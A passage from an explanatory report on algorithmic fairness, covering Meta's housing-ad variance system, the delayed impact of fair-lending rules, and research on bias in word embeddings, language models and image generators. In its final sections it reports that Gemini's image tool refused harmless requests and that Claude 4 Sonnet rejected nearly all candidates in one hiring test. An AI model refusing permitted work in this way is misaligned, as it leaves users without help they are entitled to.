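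The settlement also permits levelling down, because no rule stops total impressions from falling. Meta can reduce variance just by showing an ad less often to the group that sees it most.

Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the VRS covers only race and sex. The Fair Housing Act also prohibits discrimination based on disability, religion, national origin and other characteristics. Because Meta measures race and sex separately, it can meet its targets for both while its system still treats a group defined by the two together, such as Black women, unfairly. This problem is called fairness gerrymandering.

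### Tests with real ads

To find out what the VRS does in practice, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of ads, with the system on for only one ad in each pair. They used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, and switched the VRS on by declaring one ad in each pair as housing. They could not use genuine housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to declare those and then applies the VRS automatically. Each ad ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20.

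The researchers aimed the ads at lists of North Carolina voters, each with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. To work around the lack of data on viewers' race, they took Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, so that a viewer's location indicated their race. The two ads in a pair went to different lists so that they would not bid against each other. The ads could therefore face different competition from other advertisers, so the researchers repeated each test on three sets of voters.

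The VRS reduced racial skew. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the VRS, but fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 with it. Gender skew needed less correction because variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without the VRS.

The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average breakdown of the ads that ran with the VRS. This makes those ads look closer to the target than they may have been. But the estimate of 42% Black and 58% white nearly matches the breakdown of the voters whom Meta had matched to accounts, 43% and 57%, so the reduction in racial skew is probably real.

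The VRS had drawbacks for advertisers and users. On average, ads with the VRS reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per 1,000 people reached. A landlord with a fixed budget would therefore reach fewer potential tenants.

The under-served group still gains only if the ad was skewed enough originally. Suppose an ad without the VRS reaches 600 people in group A and 400 in group B, when the eligible audience is evenly split. If the VRS balances the audience but reduces its size by 9.82%, the ad reaches about 451 people in each group, so B gains 51 and A loses 149. But if the ad had originally reached 530 people in A and 470 in B, both groups would lose. With this reduction in audience size, the under-served group breaks even at a variance of about 5%.

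The detailed results for the hair-product ad fit this pattern. Both groups lost viewers in all three comparisons by gender, but in only one of the three by race. In a second comparison by race, one group lost many viewers without a matching gain for the other. These six comparisons cover only one ad, but they suggest that the VRS helps most when an ad is badly skewed and tends to level down when the ad is nearly balanced.

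The system also seemed much weaker outside housing. Meta voluntarily extended it to US job and credit ads in 2023 but published no targets for them. When the researchers declared the hair-product ad as a housing ad, 43–44% of the people shown it were Black. When they declared it as a job or credit ad, the figure was 55–60%, not far below the 60–65% without the VRS. They tested this with only one ad, on three sets of voters.

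### Splitting the budget

Some of the extra cost might be unavoidable for any method that balances the audience. To test this, Imana and colleagues compared the VRS with a simpler method. They divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used the VRS. In most of the 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more Black people, white people, women and men, at a lower cost per person.

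A likely explanation is that reserving a budget for each group removes the need to adjust bids by group. In a single campaign, the VRS has to bid more for people in the under-served group and less for everyone else, so it pays higher prices for some viewers and misses cheap chances to reach others. With split campaigns, Meta can look for the cheapest viewers within each group, and money reserved for one group can't be spent on another. Advertisers could also understand the method easily, because they would know how much Meta was spending on each group.

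However, equal spending does not guarantee equal audiences. If $5 buys 500 impressions among men but 400 among women, men receive 56% of the total. The number of campaigns would also grow quickly, since covering two sexes and Meta's four racial groups already takes eight. Advertisers could not split a housing campaign themselves, because Meta doesn't let them target such ads by gender. Meta would have to do it for them, using the same estimates of race as the VRS. Budget-splitting shows that Meta could probably have reduced skew at a lower cost, though Imana and colleagues do not offer it as a finished solution.

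### The end of court oversight

Despite these shortcomings, the VRS went further than the 2019 settlement, which replaced one skewed audience tool with another and did not change the delivery algorithm. The VRS adjusted who saw the ads, Meta had to meet numerical targets, and independent tests found that racial skew fell. According to the Justice Department, Meta had never before changed its delivery algorithms for housing ads in response to a civil rights lawsuit, and no court had supervised its ad delivery.

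But under the settlement's terms, the targets, the outside reviews and the court's power to enforce them all ended on 27 June 2026. The Justice Department had given that date for the end of court oversight when the two sides agreed on the targets. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* listed no court filings after January 2023 when its docket was last updated in November 2025, so the settlement had not ended early by then.

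It is unclear whether Meta still uses the VRS. In July 2026, Meta's announcement page had no notice that the system had ended or would continue, and its latest update was from December 2023. Public reporting had also stopped well before the deadline. In late 2025, the Justice Department's official case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc.*, listed five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024 and revised that December. Reports were due every four months, so several more should have followed.

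The settlement released Meta only from claims the government had in June 2022, so a new lawsuit over later ads may be possible. But a lawsuit based only on unequal results is unlikely while the Justice Department declines to enforce disparate impact. Outsiders could check whether Meta has switched the system off by repeating the paired tests, which require only an ordinary advertiser's account and public voter records.

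## Equal loan approval rates and their effect on borrowers

A lender decides who takes on debt, and a rule that looks fair when the loan is approved can leave borrowers worse off later. Researchers call this later effect *delayed impact*. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model of lending to examine when fairness rules help the group they are meant to protect and when they harm it.

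### Scores that move after the loan

The lender in the model knows each applicant's credit score, and a higher score means a better chance of repayment. There are two groups, and scores in group B tend to be lower than in group A. The lender sets a cut-off for each group and approves everyone above it. Borrowers who repay gain points, borrowers who default lose points, and refused applicants keep the score they had. Writing *p* for a borrower's chance of repayment,

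expected change in score = *p* × gain − (1 − *p*) × loss

Liu and colleagues assume that a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points if they repay a loan and falls by 150 if they default. If *p* is the chance of repayment, the expected change is 225*p* − 150, which is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. If a fairness rule brings in borrowers with a 60% chance of repayment, their expected gain is 0.6 × 75 = 45 points and their expected loss is 0.4 × 150 = 60, so their average score falls by 15.

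The lender has its own break-even point. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it makes money only on borrowers whose chance of repayment is above 80%. Liu and colleagues assume that this point is always higher than the one at which a loan is expected to leave the borrower's score unchanged, since a default costs the lender the sum it lent and a repayment earns only the interest. Under that assumption, a lender that cares only about profit refuses everyone whose score would be expected to fall, so its lending never lowers a group's average score.

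The assumption may not hold for very expensive credit. If a repaid loan earned as much as a default cost, the lender could expect a profit from anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. Borrowers with a chance between 50% and two thirds would still lose points on average, because a default takes away twice as many points as a repayment adds. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) calls such borrowers "extractive candidates".

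### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues plot the average change in a group's scores against the share of the group that the lender approves, and call this the outcome curve. In the following example, group B has 100 applicants, and the lender approves those with the highest scores first.

| Approval rate in B | Repayment chance of those just added | Expected change for each of them | Average change across all of B |
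|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | +52.5 | +5.25 |
| 20% | 80% | +30 | +8.25 |
| 40% | 70% | +7.5 | +9.75 |
| 60% | 60% | −15 | +6.75 |
| 80% | 50% | −37.5 | −0.75 |
| 100% | 40% | −60 | −12.75 |

The curve rises while the lender adds people who have a better than two-thirds chance of repaying, peaks at an approval rate of 40%, and then falls. Group B's average score still improves at approval rates below 78%. At 78%, the losses cancel the gains and the average stays the same. Above that rate the average declines, which Liu and colleagues call "active harm".

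Liu and colleagues also compare each approval rate with the one a profit-seeking lender would choose. With a break-even point of 80%, that lender approves 20% of B, and the group's average score rises by 8.25 points. Any rate between 20% and 50% raises the average by more. Between 50% and 78%, the average still rises, but by less than it would without a fairness rule. They call this "relative harm".

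A group's average can also rise even when the people who get loans because of a rule are worse off. At an approval rate of 60%, group B's average is up by 6.75 points, yet the last 20 people approved can each expect to lose 15 points.

Where a lender ends up on the curve under demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, depends partly on the size of the groups. The lender can match the two rates by approving more people in B, refusing more in A, or both. Its most profitable choice satisfies

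A's share of applicants × *p*<sub>A</sub> + B's share × *p*<sub>B</sub> = break-even chance

where *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the repayment chances of the last person approved in each group. Suppose the break-even chance is 80% and the last person approved in A has a chance of 84%. If the groups are the same size, the last person approved in B has a chance of 76% and can expect to gain from the loan. If B makes up only 18% of applicants, the figure is 62%, and that person can expect to lose. When B is small, bad loans to B cost the lender less than turning away good customers in A, so a small minority is at most risk of being lent too much.

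### The simulation on US credit scores

To see whether this could happen with realistic scores, Liu and colleagues used 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which the Federal Reserve had compiled. They compared Black and white borrowers, who made up 18% and 82% of the simulated population. They tested three policies: profit alone, demographic parity, and equal true positive rates, under which the lender approves the same share of borrowers who would repay in each group.

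| Effect on Black borrowers' average score | Default costs 4 times the profit on a repaid loan | Default costs 10 times the profit |
|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | No decline | No decline |
| Equal true positive rates | No decline | No decline |
| Demographic parity | Decline | No decline |

Demographic parity did harm only when the lender was less strict. When a default lost the lender ten times what a repaid loan earned, the lender needed about a 91% chance of repayment to break even. It therefore approved fewer people in both groups, and matching the white approval rate did not expand lending to Black borrowers enough to harm them as a group.

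Liu and colleagues prove that requiring equal true positive rates can also lower the disadvantaged group's average credit score, and that in some populations it does so when demographic parity would raise it. The rule can also make a lender approve fewer people in that group than it would for profit alone. This happens when a profit-seeking lender would already approve a larger share of that group's creditworthy applicants than of the other's.

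This simulation used real scores but assumed the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150. The repayment chances were approximate because the data recorded whether a person fell at least 90 days behind on any account, not whether they repaid a particular new loan. The simulation shows that equal approval rates can harm borrowers under the stated conditions, but not that they usually do.

### How much depends on the assumptions

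The two-thirds threshold assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's credit score unchanged. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a refusal can lower the score slightly, but consider the effect small compared with that of a default. If a refusal lowered the score by 50 points, a loan would be better for anyone with a chance of repaying above 44%, since the expected change from a loan, 225*p* − 150, is then higher than −50. A refusal might lower the score that much if it forced someone to turn to a worse lender or miss a rent payment.

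The lender may also underestimate group B. If borrowers it rates at 60% repay 75% of the time, their average score rises by about 19 points instead of falling by 15. Liu and colleagues show that underestimation widens the range of conditions in which fairness rules help. Underestimation may be common where one model covers everyone. In the Dominican Republic, 93% of women studied had higher credit scores under a separate model for women than under a pooled one, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *MIT Technology Review on IPA Study on Gender-Specific Credit Scoring* (2019). Higher scores alone don't prove that the pooled model was wrong, though. That would require data on how well the women repaid.

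A more basic objection is that a borrower's credit score is not the same as their welfare. Someone who keeps a job by borrowing to repair a car may be better off even if they later default and their score falls. Liu and colleagues say that many of their results still hold if the score is replaced by another measure of well-being. But the threshold of two thirds would change, and it could be far lower for a loan that meets an urgent need.

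### Over many rounds of lending

Liu and colleagues follow borrowers for only one round because they expect the wider economy to matter more than the lender's rule over longer periods. Later researchers repeated the process over several rounds, and their results differ mainly because they made different assumptions about how a loan affects borrowers.

*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) examines where repayment rates eventually settle. In their model, approval can give people a "leg-up" or reduce their motivation to stay creditworthy. If the groups differ only in how they respond to decisions, requiring equal approval rates (demographic parity) or equal true positive rates narrows the long-run gap in repayment rates when the leg-up effect is stronger, and widens it when the loss of motivation is stronger. If the groups would have reached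 equal repayment rates without either rule, imposing one can create a gap.

Using the same credit score data, they found that demographic parity generally led to more equal repayment rates than equal true positive rates did. They assumed a leg-up, meaning that even an unqualified borrower is at least as likely to become creditworthy after approval as after refusal. In the model of Liu and colleagues, such a borrower usually defaults and loses 150 points from their credit score. The studies also use different measures of success, and the gap in repayment rates between groups can close without either group doing well. The finding therefore does not directly contradict the 2018 result, though it looks like the reverse.

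A lender can also satisfy a fairness rule every year and break it over the whole period. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, a Google Research post on simulation software, reports this for equal true positive rates, which here means approving the same share of good borrowers in each group. Suppose a lender approves 50% of good borrowers in each group in the first year and 90% in the second. If group A has 80 good borrowers in the first year and 20 in the second, while group B has 20 and then 80, the lender approves 58 of A's 100 good borrowers over the two years and 82 of B's. Srinivasan notes that AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn check fixed data sets, which contain no such changes over time.

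Narrower approval gaps may also do little for borrowers. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) simulated repeated lending cycles. A fairness model brought approval rates closer together, but the weaker group's credit scores barely improved with or without the model.

Two studies from 2026 offer more reason for hope. Jabbari and Wang require the groups' average scores, not their approval rates, to end up close together. In a single round, this can cost the lender nearly all its profit, even when the groups start out almost identical. Over many rounds, the cost can be low if the lender invests in people who are unprofitable now but likely to improve. With the numbers used above, these borrowers have a 67% to 80% chance of repaying. Some of them repay, their scores rise, and they return as profitable customers.

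In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) studied when a fairer policy would benefit both the lender and the applicants once scores had changed. They used a rule that improves results for the worse-off group without lowering any group's approval rate. On the credit score data, with repayment adding 75 points to a score, the best policies for both sides set the cut-off for Black applicants at about 580 or lower, compared with 655 for a lender that ignored fairness. The cut-off for white applicants did not need to change. When they instead penalised any gap between the groups, the lender began refusing more white applicants, and its losses were lowest when it ignored fairness.

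However, "better for applicants" here means that the lender refuses fewer of them, whether or not their scores rise. The simulation also subtracted 50 points from the score of every refused applicant, which makes lending look more attractive than in the 2018 model.

Valdrighi and colleagues found that a lending model can become more accurate because its loans harm borrowers. In an extreme test, borrowers gained no points for repaying a loan and lost 150 for defaulting. As the lender approved more Black applicants, many defaulted, and their chances of repaying a future loan fell. The model's accuracy then rose because refusing these people the next time was more often correct. An auditor who saw accuracy and approval rates improve together could easily conclude that the fix had worked.

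### Evidence from real borrowers

There are no field tests of the fairness rules themselves. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) explains that each credit data set is a snapshot taken under a single approval rule, so it can't show how borrowers would fare under another. To measure long-term harm directly, a lender would have to use rules it expected to hurt a protected group, which would be unethical and conflict with fair-lending regulations.

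The closest substitute is an experiment in which a lender randomly approves some applicants it would normally refuse. Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit*, did this in Nigeria with short-term, high-interest loans made through mobile phones. Approval substantially raised people's reported well-being after three months, though a larger loan had no further effect. In South Africa, *Expanding Credit Access* describes a lender that asked its loan officers to approve randomly chosen applicants who had narrowly missed the cut-off. The borrowers benefited in many ways, and there was some evidence that the lender profited from their loans.

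Both results suggest that these lenders were too strict and that approving somewhat more people would have helped. They are weaker evidence about demographic parity, which could require a lender to go well below its usual cut-off. In Delis, Fringuellotti and colleagues' *Credit and entrepreneurs' income* (2025), a loan raised applicants' real income by 11% after five years compared with those refused, but borrowers who were narrowly accepted went on to earn less than those accepted easily.

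A loan's effect on credit scores also varies between borrowers, which a fixed gain and loss can't capture. In a US experiment, *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, researchers encouraged randomly chosen people to take out a loan designed to build a credit record. On average this did not change their scores, but people without existing loans did better and people who already had loans did worse.

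The greater problem in the US mortgage market may now be too little lending. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) reports that home purchase loans to applicants with credit scores of 601 to 660 fell from about 1.08 million in 2000 to 293,000 25 years later, while delinquencies are near 25-year lows. Low delinquency among approved borrowers doesn't show how rejected applicants would have managed. A pilot called Inspire100, the subject of *An Innovative Approach to Expanding Homeownership in Underserved Communities* (Neal, Mehrotra and Berry, 2026), offers some evidence. The Miami Herald reported that only 0.6% of the pilot's loans were delinquent at the end of 2025, compared with nearly 4% of loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. But the rate was in line with that of similar borrowers on other loans, so the pilot may simply have chosen low-risk borrowers.

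### Choosing a rule by its outcome

Liu and colleagues suggest replacing the equal-rates requirement with a direct focus on outcomes. The lender would choose the approval rate that raises group B's average score the most, within a limit on lost profit. In the example above, it would approve 40% of B if the profit limit allowed, stopping before the borrowers with a 60% chance. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) developed a related training method in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*. The user limits the probability that the method returns a model with unfair long-term effects, and it returns no model if it can't stay within that limit.

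Any such method needs data on what loans do to borrowers, and a lender has none for the kinds of people it has always refused. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows in simulation that algorithms trained to be fair can fail because they correct unfairness only among people whose outcomes are in the data. A lender could collect the missing data by approving a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off, as the South African lender did. It could then spend several years tracking both those borrowers and the applicants it refused.

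## Debiasing language and image models

A lender can check for bias by comparing approval rates between groups, and a hospital can compare missed diagnoses. Bias in language and image models is harder to measure, because people use these models for many purposes and the bias often takes the form of a stereotype, such as a link between women and housework. Developers have tried to remove stereotypes by editing the numbers inside a model, by training it on people's ratings of its answers, and by telling it to be fair. Each method worked on the cases its developers anticipated and failed on others.

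### Subtracting gender from word vectors

Before chatbots, many programs handled text through word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers called a vector. Software learns the vectors by tracking which words tend to appear together, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. The differences between vectors also carry meaning. For example, the difference between "man" and "king" is roughly the same as the difference between "woman" and "queen".

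Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that this arithmetic also produced the analogy in their title. Their 300-number vectors came from Google News articles. They worried, for example, that a search engine using these vectors could rank John's page above Mary's for "computer science", even if the two students' pages differed only in their names.

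To repair the vectors, they took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and calculated the main direction in which the pairs differ. Call this direction *g*, a vector of length 1. The gender bias of a word with vector *w* is then *w* · *g*, which measures how far the word points along *g*. The repair subtracts that part:

new *w* = *w* − (*w* · *g*) *g*

It then rescales the result to length 1. Words gendered by definition, such as "sister", keep their gender component. A further step makes every neutral word equally distant from both words in each listed pair, so that "babysit" is no closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather".

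Bolukbasi and colleagues had a program generate 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and asked online workers to judge them. The workers considered 19% of the analogies stereotyped before debiasing and 6% after it. The debiased word vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse", and they did about as well as the originals on standard tests of quality.

Much of this success follows from the method itself. The repair formula subtracts exactly what the bias measure detects, so every repaired word scores zero. The analogy test is not very independent of the repair either, because it looks for pairs of words that differ in the same direction as "she" and "he", and the repair removes that difference between neutral words.

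Gender can still affect the rest of the vector. Suppose each word has only two numbers, and the first is its position along *g*. "Nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), "receptionist" is (0.5, 0.9), "captain" is (−0.6, −0.8) and "architect" is (−0.5, −0.9). The subtraction changes every first number to zero. But the second number is still positive for "nurse" and "receptionist" and negative for "captain" and "architect", so a program can sort them into the same two groups as before.

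Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this happens with real vectors. They took the 500 most "female" and 500 most "male" words by the original measure, excluding a list of gendered terms, and had software sort the repaired vectors into two clusters without any gender information. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict the original gender bias of 4,000 others. They repeated both tests on a second method, which trains new vectors with gender concentrated in one number that users can drop.

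| Share of words matched to their original gender | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, subtraction method | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Clustering, separate-number method | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier, subtraction method | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Classifier, separate-number method | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. After the repair, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Compared with men's names, women's first names such as Amy and Lisa also remain closer to family words than to career words. The repair guarantees equal distances only for pairs that someone has listed.

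Some of this leftover information reflects the meanings of words rather than stereotypes. The words with the strongest female bias in the test included "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding". Gonen and Goldberg argue that software trained on biased hiring records could learn to favour men by using the remaining patterns as proxies for gender. That is plausible, but they did not test a program that makes decisions, and their experiments show only that the information is available.

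Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed the problem, which they called indirect bias. In their example, "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", largely because of gender. They reported that the repair improved this example but said the effect was hard to measure in general.

### Human ratings and dialect

Developers of modern language models rely more on preference training. People compare or rate a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred answers more likely. Raters tend to reject openly racist answers, so the model learns to avoid them.

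Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether the improvement holds when nobody mentions race. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, and versions of the same tweets in standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart begins "I am so happy". They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and compared how likely the models were to continue with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They repeated the test with 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. For comparison, they asked the models directly about Black people.

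GPT-4's strongest associations with Black people were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant", but its strongest associations with speakers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

To isolate the effect of preference training, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had none, with its successor GPT-3.5. They scored each model's top five adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

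| Average score of the top five adjectives | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about Black people | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Judging speakers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

(The journal version prints the first figure without its minus sign. The negative figure, from the preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), fits the reported statistics better.)

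Stated views became much more favourable, while the small change in judgements of dialect speakers could easily be chance. Hofmann and colleagues write that preference training "exacerbates" the gap between the two. The gap did widen, but only because stated views improved. The comparison also covers just one pair of models, which may have differed in more than preference training.

The dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. The models matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty over a life sentence 27.7% of the time for African American English and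 22.8% for standard English. No court would decide a case this way, so the figures show an association but do not estimate real harm. They also come mostly from older models, since ten of the 12 tested were versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, none of which had preference training. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each showed the same pattern in both kinds of trial.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors, and found that neither a general bias against dialect nor one against errors explained the results. The evidence is weaker for the claim that the models' output about dialect speakers is more negative than any human stereotypes of Black Americans recorded in experiments. The human figures come from studies, starting in 1933, that asked people to choose adjectives for a named group. People might have given harsher answers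 if they had been judging dialect instead.

Preference training probably failed to help because, according to Hofmann and colleagues, common sets of rated answers contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Making models larger did not help either. Larger models understood the dialect better and expressed less open prejudice, but had stronger negative associations with its speakers.

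### Associations in models that pass bias tests

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar split without using dialect. They first confirmed that GPT-4 does well on standard bias tests. One of these uses questions that can't be answered from the accompanying text, such as which of two people, one Black and one white, failed to work hard enough to keep a job. GPT-4 correctly replied 98% of the time that it lacked the information.

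Their own test adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words with groups. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so Bai and colleagues gave it a shuffled list of words and asked it to write one of two names or labels next to each. With the names Julia and Ben, and words about family and careers,

score = share of Julia's words that are about family + share of Ben's words that are about careers − 1

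A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a complete stereotype. In one reply, GPT-4 gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", which scores 1. In another, "girl" received five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" the reverse, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models with preference training, with the most bias on race. But the strongest racial results came from the words "black" and "dark", which have negative meanings unrelated to people. The bias was weaker for African and Arab names and absent for Asian and Hispanic names. So part of the racial score may reflect the use of "dark" for bad things in English.

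A second test measured bias in the models' decisions. For instance, a model wrote short profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the white candidate as the executive. Most stereotypes again produced biased decisions, though the bias was weaker than in the word test, and for sexual orientation it favoured gay people. The models refused to answer in about 20% of the decision tests but never in the word test.

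An earlier version of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), examines whether the word test predicts decisions. When GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group were about 2.7 times as high when the association score was one point higher. That difference would raise a 50% chance to 73%. But the decision came right after the word list, so GPT-4 may have been staying consistent with its previous answer.

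GPT-4 showed less bias when Bai and colleagues asked it yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. For example, it usually agreed that a female student should study science, but it tended to assign science to the man when it had to divide two subjects between a man and a woman. An employer therefore has more reason to worry about these results if it uses a model to rank applicants against each other than if it uses one to check each applicant separately.

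### Newer models and reasoning

Tests on newer models suggest that the split persists but is narrower in some of them. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports little open stereotyping but marked indirect stereotyping in models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on later models, with and without a reasoning step before the answer. They tested 15 stereotypes for which the original study had found consistent bias, 50 times each.

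| Average association score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, every model still had a clear bias. Reasoning cut the bias score by more than two-thirds for the OpenAI and Claude models and made no significant difference to the other two. The Claude comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in one model, whereas the OpenAI comparison used two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. Llama had no reasoning setting, so they told it to think step by step.

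The reduction was largest for the stereotype linking race with guilt and almost absent for skin tone. Reasoning did not reduce associations for words unrelated to social groups, such as "cause", which people rate as neutral even though it often appears near bad things. If reasoning weakened all learned associations, it should have weakened these too. It may instead help a model recognise a familiar stereotype and avoid it. That would help in some real decisions, but less when the stereotype is hard to spot, such as in a cover letter written in African American English.

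So the finding of Bai and colleagues still held in models from 2025, with large exceptions when some of them reasoned before answering. The dialect results are older. The newest model in that study was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the same figures may not apply to current models.

### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024 Google added a tool for creating pictures of people to Gemini, its chatbot, then paused the tool about three weeks later after complaints (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). The tool had produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and it appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people, according to Gizmodo (2024).

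In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explains that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for example, probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model became more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan does not say whether the tuning involved retraining the model, adding hidden instructions to users' requests, or both.

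Ethnic variety is right for some image requests and wrong for others, and the wording alone may not show which. Black Americans fought in the Second World War, so pictures of American soldiers from that period can be varied, but the same variety is false in pictures of Nazi soldiers. A model needs historical knowledge to tell the difference. A developer who scored pictures only by how many ethnic groups they included would count the false pictures as a success.

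This problem extends beyond Google. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) presents a benchmark that measures how much factual accuracy image models lose when developers intervene to make the images more diverse. It also proposes adding relevant facts to the intervention as a remedy. This may work better than dropping the diversity instruction, which would bring back the narrow range of people that Google was trying to avoid.

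### Anti-bias instructions in hiring

An employer can also add an instruction to the prompt, such as telling the model to ignore race and gender when it screens applicants. Earlier studies found that such instructions nearly eliminated bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025) repeated those tests in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, then made the prompts more like those a real employer might write.

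They used real résumés from IT workers and changed only the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, so differences in qualifications could not explain any gap in interview rates. They tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles, and averaged the results. In the simple version of the test, the gaps were about two percentage points or less.

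The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking them to reason first eliminated these gaps, but bias returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone in this last test, so the researchers replaced it with an older version. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

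Gaps reached about 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points for particular combinations of model, added details and instruction. Whenever the added details produced a bias, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Gaps of similar size remained when Karvonen and Marks removed the language about diversity from Meta's description of its culture. Every prompt contained an anti-bias instruction, so the results do not show whether the instructions caused the preference or merely failed to prevent it.

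Bai and colleagues found the opposite, with GPT-4 tending to recommend the white candidate for the better job. The studies used different models and different questions. Bai and colleagues had the model divide two jobs between two people, while the other study tested whether a model would recommend interviewing one person. A model could also favour a Black-sounding name on a résumé and still judge someone harshly for writing in African American English. An employer therefore can't assume that a model's racial bias in one task will appear in every task or always harm the same group.

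As an alternative, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal activations, the numbers a model calculates as it processes text. They averaged the activations for prompts about white and Black people in an artificial data set and took the difference as the direction for race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. For an activation *v* and a direction *u* of length 1, the edit is

new *v* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

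where *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If *b* is zero, this is the same subtraction that Bolukbasi and colleagues applied to word vectors. The midpoint matters in practice, because setting the value to zero damaged some models so badly that they could not give valid answers.

With this edit, gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. This is encouraging because the researchers found the directions using different data, in which names and explicit descriptions indicated race. The edit lowered scores on a broad multiple-choice exam by only 0.1 to 1.1 points for three models, but by 3.7 points for the fourth.

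The edit's success does not contradict Gonen and Goldberg, who tested whether gender information remained in the vectors. Karvonen and Marks tested whether race and gender still affected interview decisions, and did not try to remove every trace of either from the model. The decisions are what matter to an employer, but information that remains inside a model could affect a task nobody has tested. An earlier attempt by other researchers to erase race from two small models removed only about half the bias and worked poorly when the prompt changed.

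The edit requires access to a model's internal calculations, so the researchers could apply it only to the four open models. An employer that uses GPT or Claude through the developer's service would have to rely on the developer to apply it. The tests covered only Black and white candidates and two genders, and most prompts lacked the detailed job description that a real employer would normally include.

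### Fitting the repair to the test

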